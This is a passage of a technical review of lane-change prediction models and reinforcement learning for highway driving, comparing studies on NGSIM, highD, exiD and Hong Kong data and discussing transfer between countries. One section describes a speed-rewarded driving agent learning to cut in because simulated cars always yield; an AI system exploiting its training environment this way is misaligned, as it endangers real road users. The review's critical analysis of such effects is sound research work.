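The hand-chosen measurements on the edges and the attention mechanism each added about 5.5 points. These figures depend on the order of the steps, but they suggest that hand-chosen features are still useful in deep networks.

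Graph attention does not guarantee high accuracy either. Gao, Wei and colleagues compared models in *Lane-changing intention prediction based on spatiotemporal feature and interaction modeling*. A graph attention network with one second of input reached 78.7% accuracy, while an LSTM that accounts for neighbouring vehicles reached 88.0% and a transformer reached 95.0%.

### What the highD run of DSiGAT tested

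Asamoah and colleagues also ran DSiGAT on highD, a dataset from German motorways, and concluded that its way of modelling interactions "generalizes to another large-scale naturalistic driving benchmark". They evidently retrained the model, since they used 17,000 highD scenes for training, 3,649 for validation and 3,643 for testing, and they report no test on highD of a model trained only on NGSIM. The result shows that the method can be reused on German motorways, but it is not evidence that a model trained on NGSIM would work there without retraining.

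One of DSiGAT's inputs, the number of the lane each vehicle is in, would make a direct transfer difficult. Lane 3 is in the middle of the road on the Californian freeways but at the edge on a three-lane German motorway, so anything the model had learned about lane 3 in California could mislead it in Germany.

### Simpler models on the same data

Asamoah and colleagues evaluated older models on the same highD scenes. Averaging their F1 scores over the three manoeuvres, three seconds before the vehicle enters the new lane, gives:

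| Model | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Support vector machine with hidden Markov model | 80.0% |
| Support vector machine | 81.2% |
| LSTM | 81.2% |
| Convolutional network with LSTM | 82.5% |
| Dual transformer | 87.8% |
| DSiGAT | 91.8% |

The LSTM did no better than the support vector machine. The large gains came with attention and explicit modelling of interactions. The ablation experiment on NGSIM supports this, since the neural network with only the vehicle's own history scored 61.8%, well below the support vector machine's 73.3%. Researchers usually tune their own model more carefully than its rivals, so DSiGAT's lead may be somewhat too large. This bias is less likely to explain the tie between the LSTM and the support vector machine, because both were rival models.

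Two older comparisons test more directly whether a neural network is worth using. Khelfa, Ba and Tordeux (2022), in *Predicting highway lane-changing maneuvers*, tested six classifiers and MOBIL on 13 highD recordings of two-lane motorways. The sample included 9,125 cars, of which 371 moved left to overtake and 489 moved back to the right. All seven methods received the same eight inputs, the gaps and speed differences to four neighbouring vehicles two seconds before the lane crossing. The researchers repeated the test 1,000 times, each time with a new random split of 80% training and 20% test data.

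| | Overtaking: all errors | Overtaking: changes missed | Moving back: all errors | Moving back: changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 5.1% | 22.8% | 4.2% | 33.3% |
| Logistic regression | 6.3% | 31.0% | 4.8% | 46.2% |
| Support vector machine | 7.1% | 44.3% | 4.3% | 50.9% |
| Decision tree | 7.3% | 31.5% | 4.3% | 42.9% |
| Linear discriminant | 9.1% | 46.3% | 5.1% | 41.6% |
| Naive Bayes | 9.2% | 56.1% | 5.4% | 48.7% |
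| MOBIL | 9.9% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 54.9% |

For comparison, a model that always predicts "keep lane" would be wrong in about 14.5% of cases in the right lane and 7.5% in the left. The neural network ranked first, but it had only one hidden layer of two neurons and, with eight inputs, about 21 weights and biases. Khelfa and colleagues chose this size because shallow networks gave precise and robust predictions in early trials, and larger ones can overfit. They did not include a deep network in the ranking.

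They also tried ten ways of combining the six classifiers, some by voting and others by passing the six outputs to a second classifier. With the same eight inputs, the best combinations were about as accurate as the small neural network alone. The classifiers tended to fail on the same cases, with an average correlation of about 0.64 between their errors, so combining them corrected few mistakes.

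One combination used 24 inputs, including the car's own sideways speed, to predict lane changes four seconds ahead with an overall accuracy of about 98%. That figure overstates how well it predicted lane changes, because it missed 12.2% of the moves to overtake and 20.5% of the moves back.

In the other comparison, a neural network came last. In *Comparative Evaluation of Fuzzy Inference System, Support Vector Machine*, Balal and Cheu (2018) trained a support vector machine and a small neural network on fifteen minutes of traffic on I-80 and tested them on fifteen minutes of traffic on US-101. They compared both with a gap-acceptance model from a commercial traffic simulator and with their own fuzzy rule system. A fuzzy system uses graded terms, so a gap can be partly "close" and partly "medium". Theirs had 51 rules, including one that advises against changing lanes when every gap is close.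 All the models received only distances, except the gap-acceptance model, which also uses speeds.

| | Lane changes recognised | Non-changes recognised | Wrong "change" answers per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | 82.5% | 99.5% | 7 |
| Support vector machine | 62.6% | 92.8% | 141 |
| Gap acceptance | 58.5% | 66.7% | 698 |
| Neural network | 52.6% | 42.1% | 1,320 |

In this transfer test, the fuzzy rules did well on the new freeway, which Balal and Cheu attribute to the rules' resemblance to human reasoning. The four models have no matching scores from I-80, so the comparison does not show how much accuracy any of them lost. The gap-acceptance model also had an advantage because its developers had already calibrated it on NGSIM data.

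The neural network's result is weak evidence about neural networks in general, because something probably went wrong in training. Its two recognition rates add up to less than 95%, while random guessing would give rates that add up to 100%. To balance the classes, Balal and Cheu copied the 163 lane changes from I-80 until they were about as numerous as the 232,493 non-changes, which took roughly 1,400 copies of each. Training stopped at a mean squared error of 0.008, which would mean an almost perfect fit if the answers were coded as 0 and 1. If copies of the same lane change ended up both in the training data and in the data used to decide when to stop, the network could memorise them without the stopping data revealing the overfitting.

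Simpler models also need less computing power. DSiGAT takes 168 milliseconds per scene on an A100, a powerful data-centre processor, which is longer than the 100 milliseconds between its inputs. The LSTM takes 8 milliseconds. In *A Deployment-Oriented Simulation Framework for Deep Learning-Based Lane Change Prediction*, Forneris, Berta and colleagues (2026) used simulated traffic to predict the time until a lane change. A transformer had the lowest error, but XGBoost, which uses gradient-boosted decision trees, offered the best compromise on devices with very little computing power.

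### Recent scores on highD

The most useful current scores come from 2025 and 2026, and they are comparable only where the horizon and the measure match.

| Model | Horizon | Tested on | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network (2025) | crossing within 3 s | random sample, same sites | accuracy 97.5% |
| Transformer (2025) | crossing within 6 s | random sample, same sites | accuracy 85.2% |
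| Shi, Xie and colleagues' temporal-fusion model (2025) | 3 s | two new sites | macro F1 0.887 |
| DSiGAT (2026) | 3 s | new vehicles | macro F1 0.918 |
| DSiGAT (2026) | average of 1, 2 and 3 s | new vehicles | macro F1 0.94 |
| Byun and Kong's adaptive filter (2026) | average of 1, 2 and 3 s | new recordings | macro F1 0.94 |

DSiGAT scored three points higher than the temporal-fusion model at three seconds, but the tests differed too much to show that it is the better model. Shi, Xie and colleagues tested the temporal-fusion model on sites absent from training. They also dated each lane change from the first steady drift, which leaves less movement to detect than counting back from the crossing. Asamoah and colleagues left out lane-keeping scenes within five seconds of a lane change, which are among the hardest to classify.

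Byun and Kong's system uses a neural network to adjust a classical filter to the traffic. Its average over one, two and three seconds is the same as DSiGAT's, but the two studies prepared their test cases differently.

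## Reinforcement learning for lane changes in simulated traffic

The learned models described so far copy recorded drivers. Reinforcement learning instead rewards a model for the outcomes of its choices. The model, called an agent, drives a simulated car, gains points for speed, loses them for crashing and gradually learns which choices lead to higher scores. It can in principle drive better than the people in the recordings, but what it learns depends on how the designer writes the reward and how the simulated traffic behaves.

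### The value update

The state $s$ is the agent's information about the traffic, the action $a$ is its choice, and the reward $r$ is the number of points it receives for one step. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The agent learns a value $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward if it takes action $a$ now and chooses well afterwards. After each step it corrects the estimate:

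$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the new state, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.93$, a reward ten steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one.

Suppose the agent is stuck behind a truck and values "change left" at 5.00 and "keep lane" at 5.05. It tries the change anyway, because agents take some random actions during training to discover choices they undervalue. The next step earns 0.9 for speed and loses 0.5 for a short gap, so $r=0.4$. The best action in the new state has a value of 6.0. The bracket comes to 0.4 + 0.93 × 6.0 = 5.98, and with $\alpha=0.1$ the value of "change left" rises to 5.10. The agent will now prefer to change lanes. If the penalty for the gap had been 2.0, the value would have fallen to 4.95, so the designer's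 choice of penalty determines how short a gap the agent will accept.

There are far too many traffic situations to list in a table, so a deep Q-network estimates the values with a neural network.

### DRNet

In *DRNet*, Xu, Chen and Wang (2024) trained such a network on a simulated road with three lanes in one direction. The other vehicles followed fixed rules based on expert knowledge. Traffic was five times as dense in the right lane as in the left, so overtaking on the left was usually advantageous.

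The agent receives a grid of occupied and empty cells covering 20 m ahead, 10 m behind and one lane on each side, for the present moment and two earlier ones. A separate classifier labels nearby drivers as aggressive, normal or cautious. The agent can keep its lane and speed, change left, change right, accelerate or brake. A safety check removes any actions that look dangerous, and the agent then picks the remaining action with the highest value.

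The reward consists of three penalties. The first is for collisions. The second applies during lane changes and grows with the difference between the actual and desired distance to the vehicle in front. The third grows with the difference between the car's speed and 75 (presumably km/h), and is 43% larger if the car changes lanes in consecutive steps. Unlike MOBIL, the reward has no term for how hard the vehicle behind in the new lane has to brake.

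Xu and colleagues trained the agent, DRNet, for 200 episodes of about 8 km each and compared it with a double deep Q-network, a standard method that uses two networks to avoid overestimating the value of actions. At one setting of the sensing range, DRNet drove 19% faster, made 62% fewer lane changes and finished 22% more episodes without a collision, so the standard network must have crashed in at least 18% of its episodes.

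The paper's main score is average speed times the share of collision-free episodes, divided by the number of lane changes. On these figures, DRNet's score is 3.8 times as high, but speed and safety together contribute a factor of only 1.4. The rest comes from changing lanes less often, so a car that hardly ever changed lanes could also score well. The paper also miscalculates one comparison, describing 1.16 against 0.54 as a 2.91-fold improvement when the ratio is about 2.1.

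The score was sensitive to settings too. Raising the discount factor from 0.93 to 0.99 cut it from 1.58 to 0.85.

### Agreement with drivers in 200 recorded moments

Xu and colleagues then tested DRNet on 200 moments from the two NGSIM freeways. It chose to keep its lane in 87 of the 100 cases where the driver did, and to change lanes in 96 of the 100 where the driver changed.

DRNet was not trained on human decisions, so it cannot have memorised them. The agreement shows that a policy trained in simulated traffic can respond to real arrangements of vehicles much as drivers do. Whether the policy's choices were safe remains untested, because DRNet never drove in this traffic and no other vehicle had to react to it. As with the earlier models, a choice that differs from the driver's is not necessarily a mistake.

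Agreement with drivers who changed lanes was probably easier to achieve, because NGSIM traffic moves well below the speed DRNet aims for, so almost any faster lane with room should attract it. The 13 cases in which DRNet would have moved but the driver stayed are more informative. On a road where drivers change lanes in 50 of every 1,000 moments, DRNet would choose to change in about 170 at these rates. Xu and colleagues call it a "sharp-witted driver" that seizes opportunities but drives more safely than aggressive drivers. The 200 moments support the claim that it seizes opportunities but cannot be used to test whether it drives more safely.

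### Changing the share of connected vehicles

In an earlier study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based High-level Driving Behavior Decision-making Model in Heterogeneous Traffic*, Bai, Cai and colleagues (2019) varied the traffic and trained an agent on a simulated five-lane motorway. The agent had a front camera and received the positions and speeds of connected vehicles within 40 m by radio. The reward gave 5 points for overtaking and up to 3 for speed, and deducted 1 for a lane change, 2 for a dangerous action and 20 for a collision.

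In training, half the other vehicles were connected, and the rest were equally divided between aggressive and conservative human drivers. The tests covered five shares:

| Connected vehicles | 0% | 25% | 50% (as in training) | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and radio grid | 1927 | 1937 | 1950 | 1974 | 1969 |
| Camera only | 1911 | 1893 | 1901 | 1907 | 1903 |

Bai and colleagues see significant generalisation in these scores, but do not state their unit. The score fell by about 1%, or 23 points, between the training mix and traffic with no connected vehicles. If the score is the total reward for a test drive, that drop is slightly larger than the penalty for one collision. Without collision rates, the small change in score is weak evidence that driving remained as safe.

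*Multi-agent DRL-based Lane Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic* (2026) reports no collisions for three learned policies at any share of automated vehicles, while MOBIL crashed in up to 2% of episodes. The learned policies had help from a controller that keeps safe distances, a check on each lane change and an arbiter that stops two cars from taking the same gap. Having no collisions in 100 test episodes is also consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 3%.

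### From an intersection to a motorway merge

In *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control*, Rahmani, Körpe and colleagues (2026) trained two policies at a simulated intersection and tested them, without retraining, on a merge from an on-ramp. One policy controlled the car directly. The other only suggested a speed to a planner, which computed the car's path and braked for predicted collisions. The researchers also tested the planner alone.

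| Successful episodes | Intersection, densest traffic | Merge, light | Merge, moderate | Merge, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 53.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Policy with planner | 67.3% | 100% | 100% | 83.3% |
| Planner alone | 62.8% | 100% | 100% | 87.8% |

The policy that controlled the car directly left the road within the first few steps of every merge, failing at steering on an unfamiliar layout before it could judge a gap. In dense traffic, the policy that only suggested speeds raised the planner's success rate by 4.5 percentage points at the intersection and lowered it by 4.5 points at the merge. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that it had learned speed adjustments that suit crossing traffic but interfere with merging.

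A change in traffic density alone can also lower a policy's success rate. The urban driving policy in *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) was trained among 20 vehicles and succeeded in 57% of episodes with that number, but in only 33% with 40. Part of that drop must occur because dense traffic is harder for any policy. By contrast, *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) reports that its success rate was unaffected at densities above and below the training value.

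### Simulated drivers who always yield

All these tests took place in simulators. In highway-env, which several of the studies use, the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model and MOBIL. Suppose the agent pulls in at 25 m/s, 20 m ahead of a car doing 30 m/s. With the "normal" settings given earlier, the formula makes the follower brake at 29 m/s² unless the simulator caps it. That is about three times what a real car can manage, and braking at just over 0.6 m/s² would be enough to avoid a collision. The follower also reacts instantly, whereas a human might brake a second late or refuse to make room.

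A reinforcement learning agent rewarded for speed can learn to cut in without penalty if the simulated vehicles behind it always slow down to make room. This habit exploits the simulator's rules and could be dangerous around human drivers, who may not yield.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, provide some evidence of the difficulty of generalising to new traffic. They trained five policies in rule-driven traffic, then tested them among vehicles replayed from the US-101 recording. In their own method, a teacher policy from simpler traffic intervenes when the new policy takes risks during training.

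| Share of episodes with a crash | Rule-driven traffic, three densities | Replayed US-101 traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Huang, Li and colleagues' method | 1–2% | 9% |
| Expert-guided policy | 1–4% | 11% |
| Fine-tuned teacher policy | 2–5% | 10% |
| PPO with a safety constraint | 5–6% | 15% |
| SAC with a safety constraint | 6–9% | 39% |

PPO and SAC are two standard training methods. Every policy crashed more often among the replayed cars. This is consistent with the policies relying on other drivers to yield, though the replayed traffic differed in other ways too. But replayed cars yield too little, because they keep to their recorded paths even when a human driver would brake, so the 9% is a poor estimate of what would happen on a road. The best policy's average speed of 79 km/h is also puzzling, because it is about twice the mean speed of the recorded traffic. The test may have included only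 some of the vehicles.

### More realistic traffic

One remedy is to let replayed cars react. In *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), a replayed car follows its recording until it is about to rear-end the agent's car, and then brakes according to the Intelligent Driver Model. This prevents some unrealistic crashes, but the replayed car is then following a fixed rule at the moment its reaction matters most. *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior* (2019) instead replaces 100 recorded vehicles with copies of a policy learned from human driving. The policy was trained on the first fifteen minutes of US-101 traffic and tested on the next thirty, so it learned its reactions from only one freeway.

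Recordings can also supply the agent's view of the road. *Learning Interactive Driving Policies via Data-driven Simulation* (2021) used about 90 minutes of recorded driving to generate camera views from positions the recording car never occupied. This makes the images more realistic but does not make the simulated drivers react more like humans.

Designers can vary the rule-driven cars instead. *Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives each one a "cooperativeness" setting, which influences whether it slows down to let another vehicle in, so the agent cannot count on every driver to yield. This variety helps only with the kinds of behaviour included in the simulation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) mixed aggressive, normal and cautious drivers and blocked any action by the agent that broke a safe-distance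 rule (other designs let a rule-based expert take over in emergencies). The agent had no collisions in ordinary multi-lane traffic but crashed in 13.4% of episodes when neighbouring cars could force their way into its lane, though some of those crashes may have been unavoidable.

Human demonstrations can discourage behaviour that works only in a simulator. The survey by Huang and colleagues cites work in which demonstrations improved safety and reduced disturbance to other traffic. It also describes inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward from recorded driving. One such model weighs safety, efficiency, comfort, cooperation and lane priority. However, the agent may again learn habits specific to the place where the recordings were made.

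### Learning to adapt

Meta-learning trains a policy to adapt quickly to traffic that differs from its training traffic. The best-known method, MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), trains on several kinds of traffic to find starting weights from which a few updates give a good policy for any of them.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning-Based Lane Change Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles*, used meta reinforcement learning for mandatory lane changes before a motorway exit. They trained the agent in light to moderate traffic and tested it in heavy traffic. After five updates in heavy traffic, it succeeded in 98% of attempts and crashed in 2%. An agent with ordinary pre-training in the same light to moderate traffic succeeded in 78% and crashed in 20%. After 40 updates, the success rates were 100% and 90% respectively, so much of the advantage was faster adaptation.

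Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Quick Learner Automated Vehicle Adapting its Roadmanship to Varying Traffic Cultures*, changed the mix of aggressive, normal and conservative drivers as well as the density. An ordinary policy crashed in about 4% of episodes in its training traffic and 50.3% in new traffic. They compared three ways of adapting, using short drives of at most 200 steps in the new traffic:

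| Crash rate in new traffic | Before adapting | After 1 drive | After 10 drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 52.6% | 51.9% | 47.6% |
| MAML | 50.4% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| PEARL | 60.3% | 26.7% | 5.2% |

PEARL, another meta-learning method, summarises recent driving in a short code that describes the traffic, and the policy uses this code as an extra input. MAML did much worse here than in the study by Ye and colleagues, but their task was easier because only the traffic density changed, the agent chose manoeuvres rather than steering directly, and a safety module could replace dangerous actions.

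PEARL starts with the highest crash rate of the three and needs experience of the new traffic to bring it down. Crashes during the first few drives are acceptable in simulation, but a real car would need a safe way to collect that experience, such as letting a human driver or a cautious rule control it. Zhang, Wen and colleagues did not test whether PEARL adapts as well from experience collected this way.

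## A lane-change predictor trained in Germany and tested in Hong Kong

The aggressive and cautious drivers in those simulated tests followed programmed rules. In *Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations*, De Cristofaro, Lex and colleagues (2025) compared real drivers. They trained one transformer on German motorway traffic and another on Hong Kong traffic, then tested each on both. This measures the transfer gap in each direction, which most of the studies described so far cannot do. The results changed drastically when the team revised the paper in 2026, so the figures below come from the revised version unless stated otherwise.

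### One second of positions

The German data is the exiD dataset, which covers 69,172 vehicles at seven sites. The company behind it, leveLXData, also used drones to record 99,842 vehicles at five sites in Hong Kong. The German and Hong Kong data should therefore differ less in measurement than NGSIM and highD do.

The network receives one second of driving, sampled at 25 moments. Each sample contains the target car's position and its distances to up to eight neighbours, both along and across the road, which makes 18 values per sample and 450 in all. The input includes no speeds, so the network can only get them from changes in position. It predicts whether the centre of the car will cross the lane line to its left, the one to its right, or neither within four seconds.

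The original recordings use fixed x and y axes at each site, which is awkward on a road that runs diagonally. De Cristofaro and colleagues converted them to road-aligned (Frenet) coordinates, where $s$ is the distance along the road and $l$ is the sideways distance from a line between the two directions of traffic. If the nearest point on that line is $(x_r,y_r)$ and the road there heads at an angle $\theta_r$, then

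$$l=(y-y_r)\cos\theta_r-(x-x_r)\sin\theta_r.$$

Suppose the road runs at 30° to the x-axis and a car drives 30 m along it without changing lanes. Its x position changes by 26 m and its y position by 15 m. In road coordinates, $s$ rises by 30 m and $l$ stays the same, so any change in $l$ is sideways movement. The recordings do not include the line dividing the two directions of traffic, so the researchers trained a support vector machine to separate the cars in the innermost lanes of each direction and used its boundary instead.

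They also subtracted the car's average position from each one-second sample. This removes site-specific information, such as the lane numbers that would hamper DSiGAT abroad. But it also removes the car's distance from the lane line, except where that can be inferred from the positions of neighbouring vehicles.

### Mirroring left-hand traffic

Drivers in Hong Kong keep left, so the fast lanes are on the right. De Cristofaro and colleagues flipped the Hong Kong data to match right-hand traffic, assuming that drivers there behave as mirror images of drivers who keep right. A Hong Kong driver moving right into a faster lane then counts as changing left.

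Skipping this step can greatly reduce performance. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, trained a driving policy to imitate drivers in Boston and tested it in a simulation of Singapore, where traffic keeps left. The policy reached its goal in 42% of scenarios, and in over 90% after further training on Singapore's map. The two cities also have different road layouts, so the change in driving side may explain only part of the failure.

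However, mirroring is not always necessary. *TerraZero* (2026) trained a policy on maps of US cities without human demonstrations. The policy scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, against 0.748 for a policy whose training included Singapore. A policy that follows the lanes on its map can drive on either side of the road, but the lane-change transformer has no map, so it needs mirroring.

### What the test leaves out

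De Cristofaro and colleagues made no predictions for vehicles on ramps and excluded stretches with a curve radius below about 1 km. The remaining data come mostly from straight main carriageway, without the entries and exits that distinguish exiD from highD. These filters make it easier to compare drivers, but they leave the model largely untested on ramps and bends in another country.

The classes are balanced too. Half the samples are lane keeping, a quarter are left changes and a quarter are right changes, with equal numbers from both places. A model that always predicts lane keeping would score 50%. As with other balanced samples, precision would be lower on a real road.

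### A gap of 3.5 points, not 13.5

| Trained on | Accuracy on exiD | Accuracy in Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| exiD | 85.44% | 71.94% |
| Hong Kong | 81.96% | 75.63% |
| Both | 86.29% | 75.95% |
| Transfer gap between the two single-place models | 3.5 points | 3.7 points |

In the abstract, De Cristofaro and colleagues compare the German-trained model's score of 85.44% on the German test set with its 71.94% on the Hong Kong test set, a drop of 13.5 points. The model trained in Hong Kong scores only 75.63% on the Hong Kong test set, so 9.8 points of the drop arise because the Hong Kong samples are harder for this network. The other 3.7 points are the transfer gap. The same comparison across test sets would make the Hong Kong model appear to gain 6.3 points when tested in Germany.

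The percentages are consistent with test sets of 948 cases, so the gaps amount to 33 cases on exiD and 35 in Hong Kong. Each gap has a standard error of roughly 2 percentage points. A real loss is likely because both gaps are in the same direction, but its size is uncertain.

The change of country did not necessarily cause the drop in performance. The researchers divided the data into training and test sets by sample rather than by site, so each model's test in its own country used roads it had trained on. A German model tested at a new German site might also lose a point or two.

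It is unclear why Hong Kong is harder. De Cristofaro and colleagues suggest that drivers there may be less predictable. They also suggest that the network's design may suit German traffic, because they had tuned it on highD for their earlier comparison of architectures. Tuning the design separately on Hong Kong data would help to distinguish between these explanations.

### The collapse reported in 2025

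The first version of the paper reported far worse transfer:

| 2025 version | Accuracy on exiD | Accuracy in Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on exiD | 85.35% | 44.56% |
| Trained in Hong Kong | 39.43% | 77.64% |
| Transfer gap | 45.9 points | 33.1 points |

Both foreign scores are below the 50% a model would get by always answering "keep lane". When the team restricted that version to similar speeds, the Hong Kong model scored 23.37% on exiD. This is worse than random guessing, so the model must often have treated cues from German drivers as evidence for the wrong answer.

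German and Hong Kong drivers are unlikely to behave in nearly opposite ways. More plausibly, the same input meant different things in the two datasets, for example because one coordinate had the wrong sign after the flip. Such a mistake would not show up in the home scores, because the training and test data would share it. Consistent with this, the home scores changed by only 0.1 and 2 points between versions, while the transfer gaps shrank by about 90%.

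The team softened its conclusion accordingly, from writing in 2025 that using a model on a different population is "not always possible" to writing in 2026 that it is possible "but with serious limitations". Even the later wording sounds strong for a gap of under 4 points.

### Does speed explain the loss?

German traffic in the samples was faster on average. The 2025 version also reports that in traffic jams, German drivers mostly changed lanes to the right and Hong Kong drivers (after mirroring) to the left, because the normally slow lanes were moving faster in the German jams and the normally fast lanes in the Hong Kong ones. Drivers in both places were heading for the quicker lane, so the apparent cultural difference may come from the traffic.

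To check whether speed explained the loss, De Cristofaro and colleagues repeated the training and testing using only samples with an average speed of 20 to 30 m/s (72 to 108 km/h).

| Transfer gap | All speeds | 20–30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| On exiD | 3.5 points (33 of 948 cases) | 7.4 points (28 of 380) |
| In Hong Kong | 3.7 points (35 of 948 cases) | 0.8 points (3 of 380) |

They conclude that something other than speed must be the cause. The exiD result supports this, since the gap doubled at matched speeds when it should have shrunk. But the Hong Kong gap almost disappeared, as one would expect if speed were the cause. With only 380 test cases, each gap has a standard error of about 3 points, so neither change is large enough to rely on. The average of the two gaps hardly changed, from 3.6 to 4.1 points, so there is no sign that speed explains most of the loss, but the test is too small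 to rule that out.

Matching speeds also left other differences, since two roads with traffic at 90 km/h can still differ in the gaps between vehicles, the number of lanes and the share of lorries. The restriction also cut the training data to about 1,500 samples per place, which could itself have changed how well the models transferred.

### Regional models or joint training

De Cristofaro and colleagues propose two remedies. A manufacturer could train a separate model for each region and add a system that selects the right one, or train a single model on data from all the regions.

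Joint training worked well in both places. The joint model classified eight more exiD cases correctly than the exiD-only model, and three more Hong Kong cases than the Hong Kong-only model. Its best score was 86.29%. (The abstract attributes 86.84% to joint training, but the exiD-only model achieved that score, at matched speeds.) The joint model was trained on data from both places, though, and the team did not test it in a third.

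Demmler, Häringer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Features*, found a clearer benefit from mixing countries. They recorded traffic around Stuttgart in Germany and Sunnyvale in California with similarly equipped test vehicles, and trained a transformer-based network to predict where road users would be six seconds later. The network makes six guesses for each road user, and the error is the distance from the best guess to the true position:

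| Trained on | Error in Stuttgart | Error in Sunnyvale |
|---|---|---|
| Stuttgart | 0.71 m | 0.71 m |
| Sunnyvale | 1.78 m | 0.71 m |
| Both | 0.71 m | 0.58 m |

The German model did as well as the local one in Sunnyvale, a transfer gap of zero, but the Sunnyvale model had a gap of over a metre in Stuttgart. Demmler and colleagues attribute this to the smaller and less varied Sunnyvale data, most of which comes from faster roads. A large foreign dataset can evidently make up for a lack of local data, at least for this task. Adding the Sunnyvale data to the Stuttgart data cut the error in Sunnyvale by almost a fifth.

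Regional models are also weak when a car enters a region that has no model of its own. *To Route or to Adapt?* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) studied a path planner with four regional versions at three unfamiliar sites in Japan. Always using the version from the nearest region gave an average sideways offset of 13.7 m. Choosing the best version for every scene in hindsight would have reduced this by only 0.9 m, and none of the eight automatic selection methods beat the nearest-region rule on average.

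Fine-tuning helped much more. Training on 20 scenes from one new site, together with 200 old ones, lowered the offset on separate test scenes from 12.4 to 6.9 m. The offset measures how far the planned path deviates from the line of the starting lane, so a car that barely moves scores well. It is therefore only a rough guide to driving quality. Li and colleagues did not train one shared planner on pooled data, which would have allowed a direct comparison of the two remedies.

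### Germany, China and the United States

In *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried a compromise between regional and joint models. Their model of motorway driving has a shared part, learned from highD, and a small set of weights for the local driving culture. To move it to another country, they re-estimate only these weights, using 1.33% of a Chinese dataset or 2.2% of NGSIM.

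The researchers measured how closely the model reproduced drivers' times to collision, the time it would take to hit another vehicle if speeds stayed the same. Without recalibration, the German model had an error of 5.5 seconds in China and 5.3 seconds in the United States. Recalibration reduced these errors to 1.8 and 0.42 seconds. The recalibrated model also changed lanes about as often as local drivers did, while an LSTM trained from scratch on 5% of the local data changed lanes far too often.

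These results support using a little local data, but they are weaker evidence about culture. Most of the German traffic moved at 15 to 45 m/s and the Chinese and American traffic at 0 to 25 m/s, so the weights may reflect differences in congestion rather than culture. A model can also match the overall rate of lane changes without changing lanes at the right moments. Some other results need checking, because the paper reports identical error values for forward speed and forward acceleration in both countries.

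Transfer within one country can be easier. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) presents a model that predicts the path of drivers moving around a crash. Without retraining, the model's error rose by less than 10% both at a second site in Nanjing and in Chongqing, more than 1,000 km away. The error of the strongest competing model, an LSTM-based network, rose by up to 21%. These increases don't measure a transfer gap, because the test sites differ.

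The broadest comparison is *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (Westny, Axelsson and colleagues, 2026), which covers 24 datasets of vehicle and pedestrian movements, including highD, exiD, the two NGSIM freeways and a Chinese motorway dataset. Westny and colleagues trained path predictors and tested how well they transferred between all 552 ordered pairs of datasets. They also trained a network to summarise each scene as 32 numbers, and used these to measure how far apart the datasets were. Models transferred better between datasets that were closer together.

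Their distance measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, depends on direction. If two bell curves have the same centre but one is three times as wide, the divergence is 0.65 when the wide curve approximates the narrow one and 2.9 in the reverse case. This fits the results from Stuttgart and Sunnyvale, where the model with more varied training data generalised better. A developer could use the measure to choose training data for a new country, but would first need some recordings from there. Westny and colleagues also warn against pooling all available data, because irrelevant or poor data can make a model worse.

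### Differences between individual drivers

Drivers within one country also differ, and Kumar's swap of two drivers was too small to measure how much this matters. *NOVA* reports a larger test, on 502 Californian drivers absent from training. Its lane-change formula reached a balanced accuracy (the average recall over left changes, right changes and lane keeping) of 67.4%, compared with 37.6% for MOBIL and 33.3% for guessing. The formula works for unfamiliar drivers, but this score alone does not measure how much accuracy it loses on them.

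*DriveDNA* (2026) tested more directly how much knowing the driver improves prediction. It found that drivers have recognisable personal styles even under matched conditions. However, giving a prediction model five samples of an unfamiliar driver's behaviour reduced its error five seconds ahead by only about 0.8%, and improved its estimate of the range of likely behaviour for just 55% of the drivers.

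## Tests on new traffic densities and new road layouts

Germany and Hong Kong differ in their roads and traffic as well as their drivers, so moving a model between them cannot show which difference causes the loss in performance. Other researchers have moved models from congested to free-flowing traffic, or onto roads with different lanes, ramps and bends. Three experiments from 2025 and 2026 did this without retraining the models. One tested a lane-change decision model, and the other two tested models that predict vehicles' paths.

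### From a congested freeway to German motorways

In *An Intention-Driven Lane Change Framework Considering Heterogeneous Dynamic Cooperation in Mixed-Traffic Environments*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a decision model on I-80 and tested it on highD. The model estimates how willing the driver behind in the target lane is to cooperate, based on that driver's style (aggressive, normal or conservative) and the current gaps and speeds. An LSTM combines this estimate with other measurements and outputs "change" or "keep".

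The training data came from 307 lane changes by cars in lanes 1 to 4. Qiu and colleagues cut these into 5,295 two-second windows, about 17 per lane change, and held back a fifth for testing. They describe no step to keep all the windows from one lane change in the same set, so the scores on the held-back windows are probably too high. They then prepared highD the same way and ran eight methods on I-80 and seven on highD, where they left out MOBIL.

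| | F1 on I-80 | F1 on highD | Lane changes recognised, I-80 | Lane changes recognised, highD (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues' model | 97.0% | 77.3% | 96% | 7% |
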